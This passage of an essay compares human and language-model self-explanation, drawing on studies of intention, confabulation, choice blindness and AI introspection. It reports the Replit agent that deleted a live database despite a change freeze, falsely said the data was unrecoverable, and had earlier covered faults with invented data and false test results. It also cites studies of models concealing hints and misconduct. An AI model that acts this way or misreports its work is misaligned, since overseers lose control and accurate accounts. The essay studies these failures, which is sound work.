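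Another experiment on Yasawa supports this reading. McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, compared Indigenous Fijians on the island with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The islanders judged accidental harm more severely than the others did. When the researchers first directed participants' attention to thoughts rather than actions, the islanders' judgements changed more than anyone else's. The islanders could evidently take thoughts into account, even if they did not usually give them much weight.

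Barrett and Saxe argue that such differences are weak evidence about whether one society pays more attention to minds than another. They reanalyse the evidence that many societies punish killing without regard to intention. In one survey of historical ethnographies, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of this kind, usually for homicide. But most of the societies in the survey still distinguished accidents from deliberate harm. Their rules often aimed to compensate the victim's family, who needed support after losing a worker whether or not the killing was deliberate.

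Western societies have similar rules. American law can hold the owner of a wild animal liable for injuries it causes, however careful the owner was, and people without legal training ignore intentions when judging a driver who breaks the speed limit. In the ten-society study, the effect of intentions varied about as much between kinds of offence as between societies. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes how people rely on intentions differently when judging wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character.

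Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths on the whole community, even if the couple did not know that they were related. Everyone has to help repair the damage. Yet *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) found that the same people understand the role of intention well. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, an apology and a replacement are enough. If he does it on purpose, the village holds an assembly and may impose a further penalty.

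This makes the Mopan Maya case less puzzling. If "I didn't mean it" never gets anyone out of trouble, people have little reason to say it, even if they know whether they meant it. Danziger's observations are good evidence that communities differ in which excuses they accept, but weak evidence that the Mopan lack the concept of intention.

Children presumably learn which excuses their community accepts partly through conversation, by offering excuses and hearing the response. But they could also learn by watching how others are treated, and none of the cross-cultural studies tested how individuals learned. A language model can learn such rules from descriptions of them. If most of its training text comes from places like Los Angeles, it may learn which excuses people accept there and treat them as part of the concept of responsibility everywhere.

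### Feeling responsible

Three-year-olds can tell some of the things they meant to do from their mistakes. But according to research by Shultz and colleagues that Frith cites, children can't reliably distinguish a knee-jerk reflex from a voluntary kick until they are about five. The reflex is harder to recognise than an ordinary mistake because it involves no failed attempt, so the child has to notice that her leg moved without her moving it.

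Regret appears later still. Frith cites Rafetseder and Perner's finding that children younger than about nine judge a result by what they got, without considering what they could have got. Other researchers have found regret in younger children. In *The development of regret* (2012), O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney had children aged four to nine choose one of two boxes, then showed them the prize in the other. Six- and seven-year-olds felt worse about their own prize if the other was better, and could explain why. Four- and five-year-olds showed no sign of regret.

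Frith uses these ages to support his view that we learn to feel responsible through discussion. The order fits his view, since children talk about their actions for years before they show regret. But regret depends on the ability to think about alternatives, which may mature with age however much children talk. The studies compared children of different ages, not children of the same age who had discussed their actions to different degrees, so they don't show whether discussion made the difference.

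The tests also rely on language, the same problem that Frith's claim about animals faced. The false-belief research shows how to reduce it. Researchers could test regret and the knee-jerk distinction with tasks that require very little language, comparing deaf children who learned to sign early with those who learned late. If the late signers did just as well, discussion would probably not be the source of the experience. If they were delayed but caught up as their language improved, Frith's view would have much better support.

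Frith also thinks the Mopan Maya appear to experience responsibility differently, but Danziger described how they talk and punish, which could differ even if the experience were the same. Participants in the ten-society study likewise judged a man in a story and were not asked how they felt about their own actions. Someone who accidentally poisons a well on Yasawa may feel terrible because she should have been more careful, because her neighbours blame her, or both. A driver in Los Angeles who runs over a child through no fault of his own may also feel terrible, although nobody there thinks he deserves punishment.

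## Whether explanations of one's own actions have to be true

The police will ask a driver who has run over a child why he didn't stop in time. He may answer sincerely and still be wrong about the cause. If being responsible partly means answering for what one did, we need to know whether a sincere but mistaken answer is enough.

A speaker who explains his own action tells other people what produced it, which helps them decide whether to excuse it and how to prevent another like it. He also tells them what to expect from him, by giving a reason they can hold him to. The coding agent does both when it replies, "To free space; I should have asked first," and either half could be reliable without the other.

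McGeer's claim that people act so as to make their words true is about the second use. Frith also thinks a false explanation can be valuable. He suggests that humans have an advantage in group activities because they are willing to report the causes of their behaviour, "whether or not they reflect the true state of affairs". But he expects the reports to become more accurate through discussion, partly because we seem to recognise the causes of other people's behaviour better than the causes of our own.

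Critics of AI self-explanation usually have the first use in mind. If an engineer reads a model's account of its reasoning to check whether the model is safe, an account that is merely useful to the group doesn't help.

### Reasons that people did not have

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it had an effect, nearly all denied it.

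In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students explained this answer by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Even their agreement may not have reflected insight, because for some words far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected.

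Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused it. In one of their experiments, students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the story. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the story's impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. An outsider could have guessed everything in the readers' explanations, so the readers were in the position of Anscombe's detective.

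On this theory, people are right about themselves whenever the true cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and took the pair that seemed best, without knowing that its position made it seem best. In Davidson's terms, her belief that it was the best pair could still be the reason for which she chose it. The study therefore shows that the shoppers didn't know what had influenced their judgement, but not that they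 were wrong about what they intended to do.

Experiments on choice blindness avoid some of this difficulty, because participants explain a choice they did not make. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 customers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each container had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with one product in each half. An experimenter secretly turned both containers over, so customers who went back for a second taste of the jam they preferred got the other one. They then had to say why they liked it better.

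Only about 14% of customers objected at once. Hall and colleagues also counted people who later claimed to have noticed, and people who remarked that the jam tasted stronger or sweeter the second time. Even on this generous count, customers detected only a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The researchers promised some customers a free packet of the tea they chose, expecting this to make them more careful, but those customers noticed fewer switches than the rest.

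People notice a switch more often when the difference is obvious. *Haptic choice blindness* (2013) tested choices between objects that people handled, and found that detection rose from about 22% for similar objects to 70% for distinctive ones. People who miss a switch also don't always make up a new reason. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who had missed a switch still fitted their original preferences, and only 20% implied that their preferences had changed significantly. Someone who says "I like sharp flavours" while tasting the wrong jam may be giving the true reason for her first choice.

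### Reasons that people did have

More recent evidence suggests that people often know how they make decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In some, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

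The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films, where people had to watch a trailer for one of the films they had chosen. Many people had relied on a single feature, which made the reporting easy, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People could have done this by looking back over their choices, as the detective would. So Morris and colleagues showed all of one person's choices to someone else and paid the observer to work out the weights. The people who had made the choices did better than the observers, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that their behaviour did not reveal. They also did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

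These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of features that could sensibly affect the choice, and no list included whether a home appeared on the left or right of the screen. People seem fairly good at reporting how heavily they weighed factors they consciously considered, but bad at detecting influences they would never have thought of. Even in the newer studies, participants were much less accurate about how they combined the features than about the weights they gave them.

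This is reassuring about everyday answers to the question "Why?", because most of them concern considerations of the first kind. But to find out what happens when an answer is false, we need to follow people after they give it.

### Living up to a false reason

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden to mark on a scale how far they agreed with twelve political proposals. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them on a tablet, which had secretly moved two to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm where they stood, while the others also had to explain why.

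They accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. A few minutes later, they rated the same proposals again on paper.

| What had happened to the answer | On the opposite side a few minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it, and the participant accepted the change | 73% | 41% |
| The tablet altered it, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
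| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

People who accepted a false answer had usually been less confident of their original one, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. But the tablet altered answers at random, and the altered answers shifted more overall than the others. Asking for reasons seemed to strengthen the effect, since accepted answers shifted almost ten points more on a 100-point scale when people had explained them.

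The evidence for this last effect is weaker than it looks. When Strandberg and colleagues included the altered answers that people had corrected, the group that gave reasons did not shift significantly more than the other group. People who had to give reasons also corrected slightly more of the alterations, so the two groups' accepted answers may have differed from the start. However, a second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

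The participants had given reasons for a position they did not hold, and many of them then came to hold it. McGeer would predict roughly this, except that nobody was holding them to their word. *The right face at the wrong place* suggests other possible explanations for why people come to prefer things they wrongly think they chose: they may be resolving a conflict between their beliefs and their preferences, they may remember something better when they believe they chose it, or they may want to be consistent. Only the last closely resembles living up to what one has said.

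Changing someone's attitude is also well short of changing what they do. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* extended the research to voting intentions near real elections, which are closer to actions but still not actions. Strandberg and colleagues mention other experiments in which people became more likely to choose an option after being misled into thinking they had chosen it before. In one of these experiments, which used pictures of faces, the change in preference had disappeared a week later.

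Older research gives a reason to doubt people's explanations of their own actions. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments that changed people's behaviour by changing how they interpreted their own feelings. In most of them, what people said about their motives didn't change along with their behaviour. In one experiment, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before an electric shock but stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sound was noise, but they did not report being any less afraid.

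We therefore have fair evidence that people adjust their opinions, and sometimes their choices, to fit reasons they have given. In everyday life, we also see people explain why they did something and then behave accordingly. These observations are hard to dismiss, though measuring the effect is even harder.

Acting on a false reason doesn't always improve behavior, either. The Swedish participants ended up closer to a political position that a computer had chosen for them. If the coding agent wrongly explained that it had deleted the file because old files are seldom worth keeping, and then acted on that explanation, it would delete more old files.

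### What models report about their own processing

Researchers can check a model's explanation against its internal activity. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The network combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

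The model gave the explanation that people usually give, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did. Carrying the one does show that the sum is 95, so the explanation correctly justifies the answer, but it is wrong as a report of what the model did. This rarely matters in arithmetic, because anyone can check the sum without knowing how someone reached it. It matters more for a claim that a deletion was an honest mistake, because checking that claim requires knowing what led to the deletion.

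Another test is to plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had presumably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

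These figures are not far from the third of students who acknowledged the influence of the word pairs, but the comparison is loose. The students were explaining an answer they had already given, and an experimenter asked them specifically about the word pairs, whereas nobody asked the models about the hint. But a hint about the answer is much more noticeable than the position of some stockings. Someone who took a professor's advice in an exam and didn't mention it when explaining their answer would more likely be hiding something than confabulating.

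Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models can detect what is happening inside them. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing. The concept did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not have got it from there. Fenoglio reads the result as limited introspection that is highly unreliable and depends on the context.

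Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He asked the model for a word that came to mind and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply as though the model had written it. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he also added the internal activity for "bread" to the earlier part of the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for saying it.

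The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer did not depend only on whether the word fit. It seems to have also depended on something like a record of what the model had been about to say. Someone reading only a log would not have this evidence. The experiment also shows that the record can be false, and that the model will then explain an intention that an experimenter gave it.

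Researchers disagree about how much of this to call introspection. According to Fenoglio, some require a causal link between an internal state and the report, some require knowledge that an outsider couldn't have, and others accept any reliable account of oneself. Morris and colleagues applied the second standard with their observers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied a similar one to models in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on the same records of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, but only on simple tasks.

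All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, and they may also have learned from published accounts of these experiments how an introspective model is supposed to answer.

### Training models to give truer accounts

The errors don't seem to be inevitable. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) gave models a task much like the one with the imaginary homes. He trained them to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly generated weights, such as counting quiet twice as much as natural light. Although he never told them the weights, the models could report them fairly accurately when asked.

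Because the weights were random, a general theory of what people look for in a flat would not reveal them, so Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of accurate reports doesn't work here. After Plunkett trained the models to report their weights, their reports became more accurate, including about decisions he had not trained them to make. At least for decisions of this kind, models and people can both report how they weighed the considerations.

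When someone has done harm, we ask about much more than the weights in such a task. We also want to know whether they broke a rule, which people often have a motive to conceal. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded this report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model both misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

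That figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the model must have concealed a larger share of its actual misconduct. The arrangement also removes the usual difficulty of confessing, because the model loses nothing by admitting what it did. A person who confesses to a colleague risks making the colleague angry, and the colleague may trust the confession partly because of that risk.

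A confession of this kind also identifies which rule the model broke, but doesn't necessarily explain why. The model might truthfully report that it deleted a file without permission, then give a false reason or none. A model trained to report its misconduct could also do so accurately every time and still repeat it.

### The agent that deleted a company's database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives. Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and published parts of the conversation. Readers can compare several of the agent's statements with what Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly.

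| What the agent told Lemkin | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | True. Masad confirmed it and called the deletion unacceptable |
| It had ignored an instruction to change nothing without permission | True. The instruction was in the conversation |
| Nobody could restore the data | False. Lemkin tried to restore an earlier version, and it worked |
| It had seen empty results from the database and panicked | Neither man's public account tested this |

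The agent did well on the statements it could check against the record of its own session. It was wrong about whether the data could be restored, although this was a claim about Replit's software and not its own mind. This error could also have done the most further damage, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

Most of the public attention went to the claim about panic, which is the only one of the four that explains why the agent acted and the one with the least evidence. A frightened person may act before thinking, so panic would be a familiar partial excuse. But a model trained on thousands of accounts of people destroying data would probably produce the same explanation whether or not anything in it resembled panic. As with the full disk, an engineer could have tested the simpler part of the claim by replacing the empty database results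 with normal ones and rerunning the session.

Lemkin also reported that the agent had earlier covered up faults with invented data and false test results. So he already had reason to doubt what it said before the deletion, and its fluent confession gave him no reason to trust it.

The agent's explanation made little difference to what happened next. Replit announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Both measures would help regardless of what had caused the deletion. The agent had called ignoring Lemkin's instruction a catastrophic failure, but he complained that it then broke another freeze on changes, just after he had posted about the problem.

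A person who did this would lose much of the authority we normally give people to say what they intend. One case doesn't show how agents behave in general, and the later failure may have happened when the confession was no longer in the agent's context. But this is the kind of evidence that matters here, because it concerns what the agent did after explaining itself rather than whether the explanation was accurate.

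### A test of whether models act on their reasons

People who defend models often point out that humans confabulate too, which is reasonable as a claim about accuracy. People and models give plausible but false accounts when the real cause is one nobody would think of, and both can be accurate about considerations they were openly weighing. If we accept people's explanations despite the stocking study, we can't reject a model's explanations just because it is wrong about how it adds.

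People confabulate too, but we accept their explanations partly because they usually go on to act on the reasons they give, and their friends and colleagues notice if they don't. Human confabulation therefore excuses confabulation by models only if models also usually act on the reasons they give. Better tests of introspection can't settle whether they do, because those tests examine what caused an explanation, not how it affects the model's later behavior.

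Researchers could adapt the Swedish experiment on political attitudes for this purpose. They would give coding agents a series of files to keep or delete, then alter the record to show that each agent kept a file it had deleted. One group would only confirm the record. The other would have to explain the decision, and an agent might reply, "I kept it because nobody had confirmed that there was another copy." The researchers would know that this reason is false, because the agent deleted the file. They would then give both groups new files, some with a confirmed copy and some without.

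An agent that acts on the reason it gave should now keep more of the files that have no confirmed copy, even when they look nothing like the first file. It should not start keeping files that do have a copy. If it kept more files of every sort, it would be imitating the altered record instead of following its reason.

As with an announced plan, the agent might still follow the reason only because it was in the text it had read. To test this, a third group of agents could read the same sentence, presented as another agent's explanation for its decision. Suppose agents keep 40% of the uncopied files after only confirming the record, 70% after giving the reason themselves, and 68% after reading it as another agent's. The reason would have changed their behaviour, but it would hardly matter whose reason it was. If the last figure were 45%, we would have much better evidence that giving a reason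 commits the agent to it.

Researchers would also have to give people the same test. Nobody knows how much better people would do when the reason was their own, and it would be unfair to require models to show a difference that people don't.

The delay before the new files also matters, because part of the effect in the Swedish experiment had faded after a week. Researchers could compare agents that keep the full conversation, agents that keep only a note they wrote for themselves, and agents that keep nothing. If the effect lasted only in agents that could reread their own words, a developer could rely on "I should have asked first" only while the agent could still read that sentence.

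## Whether taking part teaches more than reading the record

The coding agent from the invented case presumably learned from thousands of accounts of people who deleted the wrong file and were sorry. When the developer tells it that it should have asked first, she adds one more account, but this one is about something the agent itself did. McGeer would expect that difference to matter, because in her comparison with chess, readiness to learn from correction counts for more than a player's initial skill. Someone who thinks the written record is enough would say the agent could have learned the same lesson from another agent's mistake.

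To find out who is right, we would need to compare two learners who get the same information, only one of whom takes part in the interaction. The closest experiments on people involve babies.

### Live teachers and recorded ones

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of all languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at telling foreign sounds apart. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-old American babies whose families spoke only English. Over four weeks, the babies attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. The speakers often made eye contact and called the babies by name. A control group had similar sessions in English.

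Afterwards, the researchers played a repeated Mandarin sound and taught the babies to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one. They rewarded correct turns with a mechanical toy, such as a bear beating a drum. Each baby's score was the average of how often it turned when the sound changed and how often it didn't turn when the sound stayed the same, so a baby who always turned would score 50%. The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the control group 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan. Babies tested later, up to 12 days after their last session, did no worse.

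In a second experiment, other babies watched or only listened to recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys. They heard more Mandarin than the first group, about 50,000 syllables on average compared with 33,000, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

The groups were small, and only ten babies completed the live Mandarin sessions and the tests. The babies also paid less attention to the recordings than to the live speakers. Those who watched the video paid more attention than those who heard only the sound but learned no more, so attention may not be the whole explanation. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on eye gaze, suggests that live speakers may also provide more cues to what they are talking about.

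The experiment has a more important limit, which is that nobody corrected these babies. Their live teacher wasn't responding to their attempts to speak Mandarin. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment that comes closer to taking part. Researchers asked mothers to answer their nine-month-olds' babbling with particular kinds of sound, and the babies began to use the patterns in their mothers' replies. Other babies, who heard recorded replies out of step with their babbling, did not. It apparently mattered that the sounds came in response to the babies' own.

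However, a responsive teacher is not always enough. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught 176 toddlers a made-up word, "modi", for one of two unfamiliar objects. The speaker looked into a bucket and said, "I see a modi!" The children had to work out that she meant the hidden object, not the one in plain view. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either reacted to the child or followed a script.

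| How the speaker appeared | Children of about 24 months | Children of about 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, reacting to the child | Learned the word | Learned the word |
| In the room, following a script | Did not reliably learn it | Learned the word |
| On a screen, reacting to the child | Did not reliably learn it | Did not reliably learn it |
| On a screen, in a recording | Did not reliably learn it | Did not reliably learn it |

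The older children needed someone in the room but did not need her to respond to them. These children had never used video calls, which may explain why the responsive speaker on the screen taught them nothing. Troseth and colleagues describe earlier studies in which two-year-olds followed directions from a person on a screen after she had chatted and played with them for five minutes. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* also reports that responsive communication can overcome the disadvantage of screens.

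Babies can learn some things from recordings alone. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies have regained their sensitivity to faces of other races by watching videos, and to foreign musical rhythms by hearing a CD at home. Young zebra finches usually have to interact with an adult bird to learn its song, but Kuhl and colleagues mention that the young birds can learn from recordings if they press a key to play them. For the finches, at least, doing something to get the song seems to matter more than having company.

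Babies can learn less from a recording because they lose interest. Language models don't have this problem, since the training procedure computes a penalty for every piece of text, however dull, and models have learned to track people's beliefs fairly well mostly from text. The babbling experiment suggests that taking part has an advantage that might also apply to machines, because a reply to the learner's own act carries information about that act.

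### A robot that learned to say "no"

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire studied this kind of learning in a robot, using the word "no". It is among the first ten words children use, although an adult teaching it has nothing to point at. One theory is that children learn it from adults who put the child's wishes into words. When a baby pushes away a spoon, for example, her father might say, "No, you don't like that." Another theory, from the psychoanalyst René Spitz, is that children learn it from prohibitions. When an adult forbids something, the child feels frustrated, connects the feeling with the word, and later uses the word to refuse things.

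*Robots that Say 'No'* tested the first theory. *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018) then tested the second and compared the results. In each experiment, ten people taught a childlike humanoid robot called Deechee the names of shapes on boxes. The researchers told the tutors to imagine a two-year-old with likes and dislikes, but did not tell them that the experiment was about "no".

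Deechee's likes and dislikes were set by giving each box a value of 1, 0 or −1 in every session. When a tutor held up a box, the robot smiled and reached for it if the value was 1, and frowned and turned away if it was −1. The robot could not hear the tutor during a session. Between sessions, software picked out the most strongly stressed word in each of the tutor's remarks and stored it with a record of what the robot was doing at that moment and whether the value was positive or negative. In the next session, the robot said the stored word that best matched its current state. It started with no words and built up a separate vocabulary for each tutor.

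In *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition*, Förster and Althoefer (2021) counted the tutors' remarks that credited the robot with feelings, wishes or a life of its own. Tutors made 3.3 such remarks a minute in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, compared with 0.6 in an older experiment in which the robot showed no feelings. Two of the nine tutors made all the remarks in the older experiment, so the habit depends on the person as well as on the robot. The word "no" was only the fiftieth most common in the older experiment, but it was among the ten most common in both later ones. Tutors also tended to stress it, so it often entered the robot's vocabulary.

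In the prohibition experiment, two or three boxes were off limits during the first three of the five sessions, and tutors had to push the robot's arm back if it reached for one. The push made the robot's value negative and made it frown. If Spitz was right, this should have given the robot good opportunities to connect "no" with a negative state. But judges found its use of "no" appropriate only 30% of the time, compared with 65–70% in the first experiment. The gap is large, though the figures are rough because the judges often disagreed about individual cases.

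Timing is probably the explanation. Tutors said "no" while holding back the robot's arm in only 18% of their prohibitions. Often they didn't touch the arm at all, or spoke before they did, while the robot was still reaching for the box and its state was positive, so the software stored "no" with a positive state. In the first experiment, the robot's state was already negative about two-thirds of the time when tutors remarked on what it disliked.

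So the robot learned more from people who described what it seemed to want than from people who stopped it. This doesn't show that prohibition is a poor way to teach in general, because a child who hears "no" just before she touches the stove can remember what she was about to do and work out what the word was for. Deechee could only link things that happened together, and Förster and colleagues doubt that this is enough to learn words like "no".

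Deechee also never learned what a prohibition is. It had no concept of itself or of anyone else, and since it couldn't hear, a tutor's "no" could not make it stop. One tutor was holding up a crescent moon when the robot happened to say "circle" and "no". He took this as a contradiction, insisted that the moon was not a circle, and told the robot not to argue with him. Förster and Althoefer suggest that when tutors say what a learner wants, they give it a chance to correct them, but Deechee had no way to do so.

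Deechee learned only between sessions, from recordings, and an identical robot could have learned the same words from those recordings. The robot needed a record of its own states alongside the tutor's words, which ordinary text doesn't include. The researchers could get such a record only by letting the robot take part, because a tutor wouldn't say "you don't like that one" without a robot there to say it to.

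### What a rating leaves out

Training on feedback also connects other people's judgements with the learner's own states, because it adjusts the weights that produced the answer. But the judgement itself usually contains very little. In a common version, a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices:

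p(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either answer. If A scores one point more than B, they should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose the developer compares two transcripts and prefers the one in which the agent asks before deleting a file to the one in which it deletes the file and apologises. The preferred transcript is also shorter and more polite, and the file in it is larger. Her rating doesn't record which of these differences mattered to her. If the transcripts in a set of comparisons differ in 16 ways and only one matters to her, each choice can at best halve the possibilities, so the reward model needs at least four carefully chosen comparisons to find the right one. Real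 comparisons are seldom chosen that carefully. If agents that ask first also tend to be polite, the model may learn to be polite but still delete files without asking.

A sentence such as "You should have asked, because nobody had confirmed that there was another copy" could settle the matter at once. It identifies the difference that mattered and implies that asking is less important when a copy exists.

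People can sometimes work out a teacher's reasons without hearing them. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes experiments in which an adult shows a child one function of a complicated toy, such as lighting up when someone presses a red button. If the adult has said that she knows all about the toy, children tend to assume that it does nothing else, and they explore it less. They reason that a helpful adult who knew of other functions would have demonstrated them. Children explore more if the adult is unfamiliar with the toy or is interrupted.

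The formula for ratings does not allow for this kind of inference. It treats every choice as evidence of how good the answers are, whatever the rater knew when she made it. If a rater approved a deletion because she thought there was a backup, her approval counts the same as that of a rater who had checked. Gweon and colleagues describe training on human feedback as an attempt to build one aspect of social learning into machines. They leave open whether language models learn from people by reasoning about those people's minds, as children do.

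Developers can also write the reasons down. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and explains why. A model that learns from such a document learns by reading, so any success would support the view that text is enough. But this text is about the learner, whereas most of the written record is about other people. Taking part could add responses to particular mistakes the model has just made, which the constitution can't provide.

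Researchers could test whether seeing reasons helps a model learn by training three copies of it on the same good decisions about files. One copy would see only the decisions, and another would also see the reasons for them. The third would see the decisions with irrelevant remarks as long as the reasons, in case extra text helps by itself. Researchers would then test all three on misleading cases, such as a file that looks like rubbish but has no duplicate, and one that looks precious but has three duplicates.

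Researchers could test the value of taking part with two more copies. One would make its own decisions and receive corrections. The other would read the same decisions and corrections as a record of what a different agent had done, much as some of the babies heard replies that did not answer their babbling. Since the copies start out identical, they should tend to make the same mistakes, and the corrections would be equally relevant to both. If both improved by the same amount, being corrected on its own mistakes would give a copy little advantage over reading about another agent's.

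### Norms that nobody has written down

Some norms are never written down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through an established pattern of sanctions, which are anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval. People can state explicit norms as rules. With implicit norms, such as how close to stand during a conversation, people agree on when someone has broken one but can't put the standard into words that everyone shares.

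Implicit norms are a good argument for taking part. Suppose the people in a laboratory never delete anything from a folder called "old". Nobody has written this down, and newcomers find out when a colleague gets annoyed. A coding agent could not learn this norm from novels and bug reports. It probably couldn't work the norm out from general principles either, because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, many norms are arbitrary.

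An agent could learn a laboratory's norm just as well by reading a transcript in which someone rebuked a different agent as by being rebuked itself. It needs evidence of the laboratory's sanctions, and the transcript provides that. Taking part still has a practical advantage, because an agent that acts will sometimes break norms that it has not seen anyone else break.

A sanction can be as uninformative as a rating. The agent can learn from the colleague's annoyance that it did something wrong, but it might conclude that it should leave the folder alone or avoid working while she is in the room. Leibo and colleagues also note that shared standards can sustain bad behaviour. If a team disapproved of anyone who reported lost data, an agent that learned only from that disapproval would learn not to report it.

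Text already supplies much common sense. Leibo and colleagues recall a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Researchers then thought such distinctions were hard to specify, but a language model already learns from text that somebody probably wants the phone back. Taking part therefore probably helps most with norms that are local, recent or hard to put into words.

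### Whether models recognise a good objection

A learner that accepts every correction will also learn its teachers' mistakes. To benefit from taking part, it has to tell good objections from bad ones.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cross-examined nine language models about 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. After a model gave its verdict, a judge model identified the kind of argument it had used, such as an appeal to consequences. The judge then asked the critical questions philosophers associate with that kind of argument, adapted to the dilemma. Two judge models scored the answers, and people settled cases where the two disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

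Most of the models defended themselves well. About 18% of the scored defences failed in at least one respect, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of these failures. Models with weak defences usually hedged what they had said rather than withdrawing it, using more words like "might" and more expressions of doubt. Only 2.1% of defences received the lowest stability score, which meant the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument.

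These models evidently don't abandon their positions as soon as someone questions them, but this doesn't show that they can recognise a good objection. A model that narrows its claim may be conceding a fair point or trying to avoid an awkward one, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish the two. On dilemmas without a clear answer, a model that hedges may even be reasoning better than one that keeps its position. Henselmans and colleagues also argue that a concession can be a step towards agreement when the model is answering to someone who can accept or reject the concession, but no one had that role here.

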